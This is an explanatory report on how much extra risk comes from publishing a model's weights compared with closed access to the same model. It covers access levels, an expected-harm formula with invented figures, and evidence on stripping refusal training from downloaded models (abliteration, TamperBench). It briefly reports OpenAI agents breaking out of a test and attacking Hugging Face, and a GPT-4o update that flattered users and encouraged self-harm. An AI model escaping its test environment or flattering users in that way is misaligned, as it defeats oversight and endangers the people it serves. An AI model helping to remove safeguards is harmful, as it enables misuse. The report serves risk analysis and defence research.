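# The Added Risk of Open Weights over Closed Access to the Same Model

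## The same model behind an interface and as a download

A finished AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, describes weights as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. During training, a computer adjusts billions of these numbers, a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. The finished file contains everything the model has learned, so anyone with a copy can have the trained model without doing the training or paying for it.

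The developer can then keep the file on computers it controls and let people send requests to it, which is closed access, or publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Keeping the file lets the developer monitor and restrict what people do with the model, which it mostly can't do after publishing the file. People disagree about how much additional harm follows from this, and much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things.

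### Weights, and the ways of reaching them

Running a model means loading its weights onto suitable chips and computing an answer to each prompt. A laptop can run a small model, but some open models are much larger. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving or retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. People without the machines can rent them, but the claim that anyone can run an open model is still less true of the largest models than of small ones.

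Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on chosen data. Firms use it to adapt models for legal drafting or medical notes, and researchers use it to adapt them to languages that the big developers neglect. It can also undo a model's safety training.

Between full secrecy and full openness Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the company can use the model (Google's Flamingo).
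- Hosted access: people use it only through a particular application (the image generator Midjourney v7).
- API access: customers' own programs send requests to the model over a programming interface, or API (Anthropic's Claude 4).
- API access with fine-tuning: customers can also have a version trained on their data, without ever receiving the weights (OpenAI's GPT-5).
- Open weights: anyone can download the model and run it (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1).
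- Weights, training data and code, with restrictions on use (BLOOM, from the BigScience project).
- Weights, data and code with no restrictions.

The first four levels count as closed. Most models called "open source" belong on the fifth level, because their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the weights are the part that matters for risk, because repurposing a model requires them.

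Closed access can mean anything from a tightly filtered app to a permissive API with fine-tuning, and releasing the weights adds less risk if the alternative was the API. Open-weight models are also still available through interfaces, because third-party hosts and the developers themselves sell access to them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, notes that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, can go on selling API access and subscriptions after giving the weights away. Many users of an open model therefore never handle the weights themselves, and the added risk comes from the people who do.

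### Which safeguards travel with the file

Model-level safeguards are built into the weights, chiefly as a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards run outside the model, on the host's computers. Bengio and colleagues list several things a host can monitor for problems, including the user's request and the model's output, internal computations and written chain of reasoning. The host can then log the exchange, block or alter the answer, or shut the system down. Hosts can also check who their customers are and ban individual customers.

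A download contains only the first kind of safeguard. A developer can ship a filter alongside the weights, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think such tools are well worth releasing, but they note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable them. Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training survives further training by others. They add elsewhere in their framework that dangerous knowledge filtered out of the training data is also missing from the download, and users cannot reactivate what the model never learned. A licence that forbids harmful uses also accompanies the weights, but it may not prevent those uses. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese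 military purposes despite an explicit prohibition in the licence.

GLM-5.3 went from restricted access to downloadable weights within two weeks. In mid-August 2026, Z.ai offered it only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, listed the protections: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the company published the weights on 25 August. The refusal training is part of the published weights, but screening and monitoring are left to whoever runs the model. The episode shows how protections change when a model is released, but it doesn't measure the added risk. Access for a few vetted partners is far narrower than the paid interface through which most closed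 models reach the public.

How much the loss of system-level safeguards matters depends on who has the copy. In guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and Nvidia write that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, and they advise companies to build their own. A bank that runs an open model can add filters and access controls, but someone who wants the harmful output will not.

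The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos goes further in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calling the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". That seems too strong, because refusal training is part of the downloaded model and works unless the user removes it. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do that, and they worry instead about the highly motivated minority.

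### Added risk as a difference

Added risk, in the sense used from here on, is the expected harm if a developer publishes a model's weights, minus the expected harm if it offers the same model only by closed access. Expected harm means each possible harm weighted by its probability. Writing $H$ for the expected harm in the world as a whole:

$$\text{added risk} = H_{open} - H_{closed}$$

The comparison is between open weights and closed access to the same model, on the same date and with the same other tools available.

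The second term is not zero, because people misuse closed models and thieves may steal their weights. Such a theft would make the model open without the developer's consent, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The added risk of open weights includes only the harm beyond what would occur if the model were closed.

The difference can also be negative. If publishing the weights lets defenders prevent more harm than it lets attackers cause, $H_{open}$ falls below $H_{closed}$. Benefits such as cheaper software and wider access to research tools are separate from this difference, and should be weighed against the added risk once someone has estimated it.

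People often use three other quantities in place of this one. The total risk of a model is all the harm people do with its help, including harm they would have done by other means. Marginal risk, $H_{open} - H_{none}$, compares the open release with a world in which the model does not exist and people use other models, search engines and books. The third compares today's open models with today's closed ones, which are different models with different abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that open models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on its cyber tests, so this comparison combines the effect of openness with the effect of that lag.

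A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that without a new coding model there would be 100 serious break-ins worldwide next year. If the developer offers the model by closed access, defenders use it to find and repair flaws, filters stop most attackers, and the number of break-ins falls to 90. If the developer publishes the weights, defenders get at least as much help, but so do attackers, and there are 98 break-ins. Of those 98, attackers use the new model in 20, open models (including this one) in 25, and other companies' stronger closed models in 40.

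| Question | Calculation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total risk: how many break-ins involve the open model? | count | 20 |
| Marginal risk: does publishing it leave the world worse off than no model at all? | 98 − 100 | No: 2 fewer |
| Today's models: which kind do attackers use more? | 25 against 40 | Closed |
| Added risk: does publishing it do more harm than closed access would? | 98 − 90 | Yes: 8 more |

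A supporter of open weights could truthfully cite the second and third rows and an opponent the first and fourth, and the two would not contradict each other.

The added risk is the marginal risk of the open release minus the marginal risk of the closed one (here, −2 − (−10) = 8). Added risk still depends on what other models are available. If an equally capable model can already be downloaded, attackers will use that one whatever the developer decides, and both marginal and added risk shrink towards zero.

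Marginal risk is the more familiar measure in policy, and Bengio and colleagues discuss it as one way to judge open releases. They caution that estimating a system's effect on downstream harm is complex and depends on context, and that small increments from successive releases can compound into a large increase in total risk, even if each one looked acceptable. The second warning also applies to added risk.

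### The disagreement in 2026

The public dispute intensified in July 2026, after reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of firms published an open letter. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the original version, which had 25 signatories. The letter had 77 when Anthropic replied three days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and more than 270 as of 3 August, according to Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

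The signatories oppose prohibition, yet they concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control and others can modify the model in ways that are hard to trace or reverse. They make three arguments that bear on the difference between the two releases. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that more people can find and repair flaws in an open model, and that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders do not notice. The first two would lower $H_{open}$ and the third would raise $H_{closed}$. The signatories do not estimate the size of any of these effects, and they claim only that openness "may be" among the most important paths to safety. Their warning about a few providers controlling advanced AI concerns the whole market, so comparing two releases of one model cannot settle it.

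At least one real case supports the argument about defenders. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, the main hub for sharing open models. Commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A closed provider's filters can therefore obstruct defence, but this case doesn't show how often that happens or whether openness is the only solution. Hall also quotes the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster, who says that some providers already give special access to people studying defensive security.

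Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign the letter, replied in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also wrote that open-weight models "potentially present a higher risk", because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw them. He would use mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to determine whether open weights do present a higher risk and whether developers can mitigate it. He disagrees with the letter about defence, and thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years.

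His colleagues have not always been as cautious. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, as saying in November that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". The definition implies only that they have fewer controls, and the claim that they cause more harm needs evidence. Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation replied that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities, and that visible ones can be fixed. That is fair for organisations that install the fix, but an attacker can keep the old copy.

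Some objections to restriction do not concern added risk. The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, also in Hall's article, doubts that restraint by American developers would stop malicious actors elsewhere from obtaining comparable models. This is a claim about marginal risk, and it could be correct even if opening a given model were plainly worse than keeping it closed. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* does compare open models with "equally powerful closed models" and calls the belief that open ones carry greater risk misguided, but it argues mostly from flexibility, cost and the dangers of government favouring one kind of model.

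Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, state firmly how open weights add risk but say little about how much. They write that both open and closed models can have safeguards, but that an open model's safeguards are much easier to remove, its use is harder to monitor, and its release is irreversible. They add that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. They also say that openness benefits research, poorer regions and users who want to keep sensitive data on their own machines, and that it lets more people test the model for flaws. They think these benefits may outweigh the additional risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite that judgement without its condition, which makes it sound much more permissive than it is.

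Companies on every side have money at stake. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused the leading closed labs of wanting "the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. Amodei denied any such aim, but Anthropic does depend on selling access. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang led the letter, is betting that customisable models will increase demand for its chips and software, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Google and OpenAI are harder to place. They signed, although both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. Three weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with near-state-of-the-art cyber skills.

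The framework by Tse and colleagues deserves more weight than any of this because it includes an admission against interest. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, wrote it with Z.ai, which is known for publishing weights. Tse and colleagues concede that the same dangerous capability is more likely to lead to unmitigated misuse in an open release than in a closed one, so open models should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability. They leave out loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human oversight, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. They do not say how much lower the threshold should be.

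## What possession of the weights allows, and how the risks combine

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, listed five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones:

- Broader access: almost anyone can obtain the weights, whatever the developer's rules say. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved users in 2023, and copies spread regardless.
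- Greater customisability: users can adapt the model in more ways than a provider would permit.
- Local adaptation and inference: users can retrain and run the model on their own hardware, without sending data to anyone.
- No way to rescind access: the developer can stop offering the file but can't delete existing copies.
- No way to monitor or moderate use: by default the developer doesn't see what people ask or what the model answers.

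Local inference lets a hospital protect patient records by running a model on its own machines, but it also lets a criminal use a model without anyone else seeing the requests.

The list needs rearranging to be useful for estimating added risk. Local inference and the lack of monitoring overlap heavily. Customisability covers both switching off refusals and teaching the model new skills, which a closed provider guards against in different ways. Broader access concerns how many people have the model rather than what any of them can do with it. Sorting the list by which of the provider's controls a user escapes gives five abilities: removing refusals, fine-tuning, unobserved use, unlimited volume and permanent possession.

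### The control that each ability defeats

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes the defences of a hypothetical closed model. Besides the usual refusal training, filters, identity checks and bans, its developer reports the worst offenders to the authorities, pays for reports of jailbreaks and patches vulnerabilities every 24 hours. A real provider would probably also limit each customer's usage and screen fine-tuning jobs. Someone who holds the weights escapes all of these defences, but most people who misuse a model would need to escape only some of them.

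Removing refusals undoes the model's refusal training. This matters on its own to someone who wants a single answer that the model can already produce. That person does not need to train the model further or send many requests, and may send too few for a provider to notice a pattern. The calculations below count refusal removal together with the loss of the provider's filters, because both determine whether a user gets a usable answer.

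Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model on material the provider would not allow. Even an image generator that refuses nothing may be poor at depicting a particular private individual until someone trains it on pictures of her. Kapoor and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned open image models to make sexual images of specific people without their consent, and that non-experts can easily use such a model once someone shares it. Casper and colleagues add that modified open image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. Some closed services also offer fine-tuning, with tighter limits, so holding the weights mainly expands an ability that some customers already have.

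Someone who runs the weights privately avoids identity checks, logging, bans and reports to the authorities. Refusals do little to stop attackers from searching software for security flaws, because defenders make the same requests and a useful model has to answer them. A provider might still notice that an unverified customer is probing somebody else's systems. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that providers would do this reliably, since they would have to tell malicious searches from legitimate ones. If they are right, private use adds less risk here than it seems to, because a provider's monitoring might have missed the attacker anyway.

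Someone who runs the weights themselves has no provider's usage caps and can generate as much as they can pay for in chips and electricity. Volume alone matters for spam and some kinds of phishing, where each message looks innocent and the harm comes from sending millions. But volume may not often be the main problem. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver of change in expected harm. The reasons given for the estimates included the danger of attracting police attention and a lack of infrastructure. Most of the estimates came from a language model playing the part of experts, which makes them weak evidence, but the reasoning is plausible because a gang that can write a million emails still needs a way to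 send them.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer force them to accept a patch or stop using the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads and could not have been recalled. The GPT-4o problem arose without anyone removing a safeguard or hiding from the provider, so the control that mattered was OpenAI's ability to withdraw the model.

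### Types of actor

Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of people who might misuse an open model. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on tools that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it, and well-resourced actors have data, money and chips comparable to an AI developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An ordinary user's chance of getting help from an open model therefore depends less on their own skill than on what more capable people have already shared.

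Skill with AI models is separate from the skill needed to cause a particular harm, so a microbiologist may be unable to alter a model and a machine-learning engineer may know nothing about pathogens. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. He argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated when they test models, which makes the results hard to interpret or compare. Clymer and colleagues state their assumptions more explicitly than most. Their "novice" has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

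Two types, novices and skilled actors, are enough to show how the abilities combine, although a serious estimate would need more.

### An accounting formula

Expected harm is the sum, over types of actor $i$, of five quantities multiplied together:

$$H = \sum_i N_i \, a_i \, u_i \, s_i \, h_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of people of that type who would try to use the model to cause harm, and $a$ is the chance that a given one of them gets usable help from it. $u$ is the chance that nobody then stops that person through control of the model, $s$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds given help and no such interruption, and $h$ is the size of the harm. The added risk is this total with open weights minus the total under closed access.

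Ordinary policing and the victim's own defences belong in $s$ because they work against users of both open and closed models. A provider's bans and reports belong in $u$ because they are possible only where the provider can see what people are doing.

| Ability | Quantity that it mainly changes |
| --- | --- |
| Removing refusals | $a$, the chance of usable help |
| Fine-tuning | $s$, the chance of success, and sometimes $a$ |
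| Unobserved use | $u$, the chance that nobody intervenes |
| Unlimited volume | attempts per person, which raise $s$ or the number of successes |
| Permanent possession | the number of years over which the harm continues |

Broader access can raise $N$, or raise $a$ among people whom a closed provider would have turned away.

Published models have a similar structure. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies attack volume by success and harm, then scales the harm that AI adds by an "exposure scalar" for the form of release. The scalar is 1 for a public API and lower for more restricted access, and it can exceed 1 for open weights. In the formula above, $a$ and $u$ cover much of what that scalar covers, and keeping them separate makes it easier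 to see which control has failed.

The chance of usable help also depends on the attacker's patience. In the model by Clymer and colleagues, safeguards work by slowing the attacker down. An attacker who makes $Q$ requests a day needs $r/Q$ days to make $r$ requests of a model that answers everything. With safeguards he needs $r/Q + E(r)$ days, where $E(r)$ is the time spent getting past them. Suppose a project needs 40 days of help and the safeguards add 30. The project then takes 70 days, so an attacker willing to spend 60 gives up before finishing, but one willing to spend 90 still gets all the help he wanted. This is one reason to expect closed safeguards to reduce $a$ much more for novices than for determined professionals.

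### A worked example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented, and each success does 1 unit of harm.

| | 1,000 novices | 10 skilled actors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of usable help, closed access | 2% | 70% |
| Chance of usable help, open weights | 60% | 95% |
| Chance that nobody stops them, closed access | 50% | 70% |
| Chance that nobody stops them, open weights | 100% | 100% |
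| Chance of success | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected harm, closed access | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Expected harm, open weights | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Under closed access, for example, 20 of the 1,000 novices get help and 10 of those are not stopped. Each of the 10 has a 0.1% chance of success, which gives 0.01 expected successes. The total is 0.50 expected successes for closed access and 1.55 for open weights, so the added risk is 1.05 expected successes.

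Skilled actors cause 98% of the harm when the model is closed, but novices account for more than half of the added risk (0.59 of 1.05). Someone who studied only misuse of the closed model would see almost no successful novices and might wrongly conclude that novices don't matter to the release decision.

### Why the separate shares do not add up

If users could remove the refusals but the provider kept monitoring them, expected harm would be 0.965, which is 0.465 more than under closed access. If the refusals stayed but the monitoring disappeared, expected harm would be 0.72, an increase of 0.22. These increases total 0.685, but publishing the weights adds 1.05. The remaining 0.365 arises only when both controls fail together.

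Among the novices, for example, 20 get help under closed access and monitoring stops 10 of them, so removing only the monitoring would let 10 more continue. Without refusals, 600 get help, and the same monitoring would have stopped 300. A download removes both controls, so neither can limit the damage from losing the other.

Writing $a'$ and $u'$ for the open-weight values, the change in the product splits into three parts:

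$$a'u' - au = (a'-a)\,u \;+\; a\,(u'-u) \;+\; (a'-a)(u'-u)$$

The last part is the interaction. In this example $N \times s \times h$ equals 1 for both types, so the parts translate directly into harm:

| | Novices | Skilled actors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing refusals alone | 0.29 | 0.175 | 0.465 |
| Losing monitoring alone | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Only when both happen | 0.29 | 0.075 | 0.365 |
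| Added risk | 0.59 | 0.46 | 1.05 |

Nobody can therefore rank the abilities by dividing the added risk among them, because each one's share depends on the order in which the safeguards are lost. Losing the monitoring accounts for 56% of the added risk if the refusals are lost first, but only 21% if the monitoring is lost first. Both figures are correct, so a person arguing for or against monitoring could pick the convenient one.

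The Shapley value, a standard way to divide up a joint effect, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here it assigns about 0.65 to refusal removal and 0.40 to the loss of monitoring. Murray and colleagues apply Shapley values to the logarithm of harm, because logarithms turn a product into a sum and the order then makes no difference. Applied separately to each type of actor in this example, their method attributes 83% of the proportional increase among novices to refusal removal but only 46% among skilled actors, so the ranking of the two factors changes with the type of actor. Using logarithms doesn't settle the ranking for the total either, because the total is a sum over novices and skilled actors.

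These shares also don't measure how much a safeguard would reduce harm. If a developer could make refusals impossible to remove from published weights, and nothing else changed, expected harm would fall from 1.55 to 0.72. This reduction of 0.83 is larger than both the 0.465 that refusal removal adds alone and its Shapley value of 0.65. Durable refusals prevent more harm in an open model because there is no monitoring to catch misuse when refusals fail.

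### Which inputs change the answer most

Each row below changes one assumption in the example and keeps the rest.

| Change | Closed | Open | Added risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 1.55 | 1.05 |
| Novices succeed 1% of the time, not 0.1% | 0.59 | 6.95 | 6.36 |
| Novices succeed 0.01% of the time | 0.49 | 1.01 | 0.52 |
| Each success by a skilled actor does 10 times the harm | 4.91 | 10.10 | 5.19 |
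| Only 10% of novices get usable help from the weights | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Closed access gives usable help to 10% of novices, not 2% | 0.54 | 1.55 | 1.01 |
| Closed refusals and filters make no difference | 0.965 | 1.55 | 0.585 |
| Closed monitoring stops nobody | 0.72 | 1.55 | 0.83 |

The number of attackers, their chance of success and the size of the harm can change the estimate of added risk most, because these figures may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The number of novices whom open weights help matters a great deal, but the number whom the closed model helps is so small that a fivefold increase barely changes the estimate.

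The inputs that most affect the risk estimate are also hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about one ransomware scenario and found that they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Language models given the same task estimated probabilities within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiplied, the resulting estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

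The evidence is weakest for the inputs that distinguish open weights from closed access. Anterola and colleagues based total annual cybercrime losses on an outside estimate of $500 billion (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They had no comparable source for the effect of release conditions, and call their values illustrative priors. With those values, keeping the extra annual harm from a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview below $1 billion would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under a public API. This implies that a public API would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year. Such an estimate is useful for identifying the facts an auditor would need, but it shouldn't be the basis for a release decision.

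The last two rows of the table are relevant to the argument that closed safeguards are too weak to matter. If the closed model's refusals and filters make no difference, a bit more than half of the added risk remains, because the provider can still catch people who misuse the model. The added risk falls to zero only if the monitoring is useless too. Kapoor and colleagues were right to warn against assuming that closed releases are safe, and assuming that they have no working defences requires the same caution.

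### What the simple example leaves out

Some people whom the model refuses would still succeed, especially skilled ones, but the example assumes that none do. If a skilled actor has a 4% chance of success without the model's help, and monitoring stops none of the people who get no help, the added risk falls from 1.05 to 0.95.

It also treats every novice's chance of help as independent, which is wrong for both kinds of access. Suppose only 5% of novices could remove an open model's refusals themselves, and another 55% get help only because somebody shared an altered copy. Without that sharing, the added risk would be 0.50. Closed models have a similar weakness, since one person can find a universal jailbreak and post it for everyone, but the developer can respond. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues with illustrative settings, risk passed the developer's limit three months after a universal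 jailbreak appeared, which would leave time to patch the model or restrict access. An attack that needs only a few days of help would leave much less time.

Fine-tuning raises the chance of success, which the example holds fixed. If it doubled the skilled actors' chance of success with the open weights, added risk would rise by 0.95, from 1.05 to 2.00. The same doubling through a closed fine-tuning service, with refusals and monitoring intact, would add only 0.49 to the closed total. Fine-tuning, like the loss of monitoring, is therefore more dangerous in combination with the other abilities.

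If the developer withdraws the closed model after six months, its total stops at 0.25, but the open copies go on causing 1.55 a year for as long as attackers find them useful and nothing else changes. How long that lasts depends on how quickly better models and defences appear.

Finally, the example counts only attackers. Defenders who hold the weights might find flaws or build detection tools that lower every attacker's chance of success. With these figures, they would have to lower it by about 68% to bring the open total to 0.50. If closed access gave defenders some of this help, the closed total would fall too, and the open release would need a larger reduction to match it.

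## Removing refusals from downloaded weights

Safety training teaches a model to decline some requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. The model acquires most of its abilities earlier, during pretraining, the long first phase of training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) concludes from earlier research that a capability is extremely hard to remove after pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that hardly change, so a little more training can bring them back.

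Someone with a model's weights can alter the numbers that produce refusals, and the altered copy will answer plainly worded requests from then on. A common form of this is called abliteration. Someone using a closed model has to find a prompt that gets around the refusal, and may need a new one when the provider patches the old one.

External filters are weaker still, because the model runs just as well without them and the user can simply leave them off.

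### How cheap and common removal has become

In May 2026 the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the newspaper's account in The Irish Times, reports that this took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions on topics the original had refused to discuss. The tool's author told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

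NPR counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WXXI News). Casper had already found about 7,000 by searching the site for either of two labels that people attach to altered models (*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, 2025 talk), so the total depends a good deal on the search terms.

These numbers show that altered models are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of harm. The total of 13 million downloads is the author's own figure and averages about 3,700 per model. One person can download many models, or the same one several times, and may never use any of them for anything harmful. The tenfold rise on Hugging Face may also overstate the growth in unrestricted models. Abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods, so some of the people making them would probably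 have used an older method two years ago.

Because the models run on private machines, little is known about what people do with them. NPR's article gives anecdotal evidence of misuse. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a member of a cybercrime forum recommended the removal tool to a would-be phone scammer. Neither case shows that an attack took place. Others use altered models to make pornography, or for legitimate work in security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The counts suggest that $a$ in the earlier formula, the chance of usable help, is high for anyone who wants an altered copy of a popular small model. They don't measure how many people want one in order to cause harm, or how often those people succeed.

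### What ready-made copies change

Once one competent person has shared a copy with the refusals removed, as in the earlier worked example, everyone else only needs to be able to run it. Many more people can run a model than can change one.

Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that making an altered model once took a senior data scientist, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. Most people who want an altered model don't even need to make one.

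Hosting sites could take down altered copies. Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, because there are so many. The developer of the removal tool told NPR that he is working to keep it available if sites such as Hugging Face act against altered models. Takedowns would probably still stop some novices, who rely most on finding a copy through an easy search.

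Altered models may also do harm by encouraging people's harmful plans. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some of them cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb, and worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact. Ordinary chatbots have this problem too, and some parents have accused them of encouraging children to harm themselves. Nobody has measured how much worse the altered models are.

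### Whether removal is free and complete

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether refusals can be removed without much loss of general ability. In *TamperBench*, they attacked 21 open models of up to about 8 billion parameters in nine ways. They ran 40 trials of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A separate scoring system rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and how convincing they were. The attacks pushed all 21 models above 0.74, including five that had been specially trained to resist such attacks.

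Without the limit on lost ability, some of the most "harmful" versions were badly damaged. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. A model damaged this badly by careless removal may agree to any request but give little useful help with it. The attacks that met the limit were the best of many attempts, and a person making a single attempt would often do worse. These difficulties give the public only limited protection, because one careful person can publish a good version for everyone else, though a novice who picks a copy at random might still get a bad one.

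A model can also score highly with answers that are detailed and convincing but wrong. Removing its refusals doesn't add knowledge or skills it lacks, and people without expertise would be least able to notice the mistakes. Fine-tuning can add missing skills, but it requires suitable data and more work than removing refusals.

As far as anyone has tested, larger models aren't harder to alter. In preliminary experiments by Hossain and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same attack, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored close to the smaller Qwen3. Larger models are harder to run, though, because they need more memory. At one byte each, the 320 billion parameters of GLM-5.3 take up about 320 gigabytes, which is 20 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. People can rent the machines, and Anthropic has tested an altered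 copy of GLM-5.3, but a novice with a $400 laptop can run only a small altered model, which refuses nothing but knows less than a large one.

Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and pointed to its safety evaluations before release. A person close to Meta said that the company assesses what its open models can do and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Both responses focus on what the model can do, which is sensible if refusals can be removed in minutes. But the evaluations need to cover the altered model as well as the original. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release.

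### Training a model to resist alteration

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to train away. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive them. It was meant to suppress hazardous knowledge while leaving users free to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, such as economics. A protected Llama-3-8B scored 28% on questions about hazardous biology, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

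TAR did less well in later tests. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model's worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% without the protection. Eight points of that drop came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Of the seven defences the team rebuilt and tested, four made almost no difference to the average harmfulness of the attacked chat models, and two removed most of the Llama models' ability without preventing much harm.

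Some defences work against weak attacks. When the researchers limited the attacker to 64 training steps (each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples) and to data that was only 2% harmful, a tuned version of one defence cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The defences they tuned this way were largely useless against a full-strength attack. A closed fine-tuning service could impose such limits on its customers, but someone with the weights chooses how long to train and on what data.

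Researchers often report that their defences withstand hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. In his talk, Casper gave a lower estimate of a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred. The gap suggests that researchers tend to test their own defences too gently, so a new claim of tamper resistance deserves little trust until another team has tried to break the defence.

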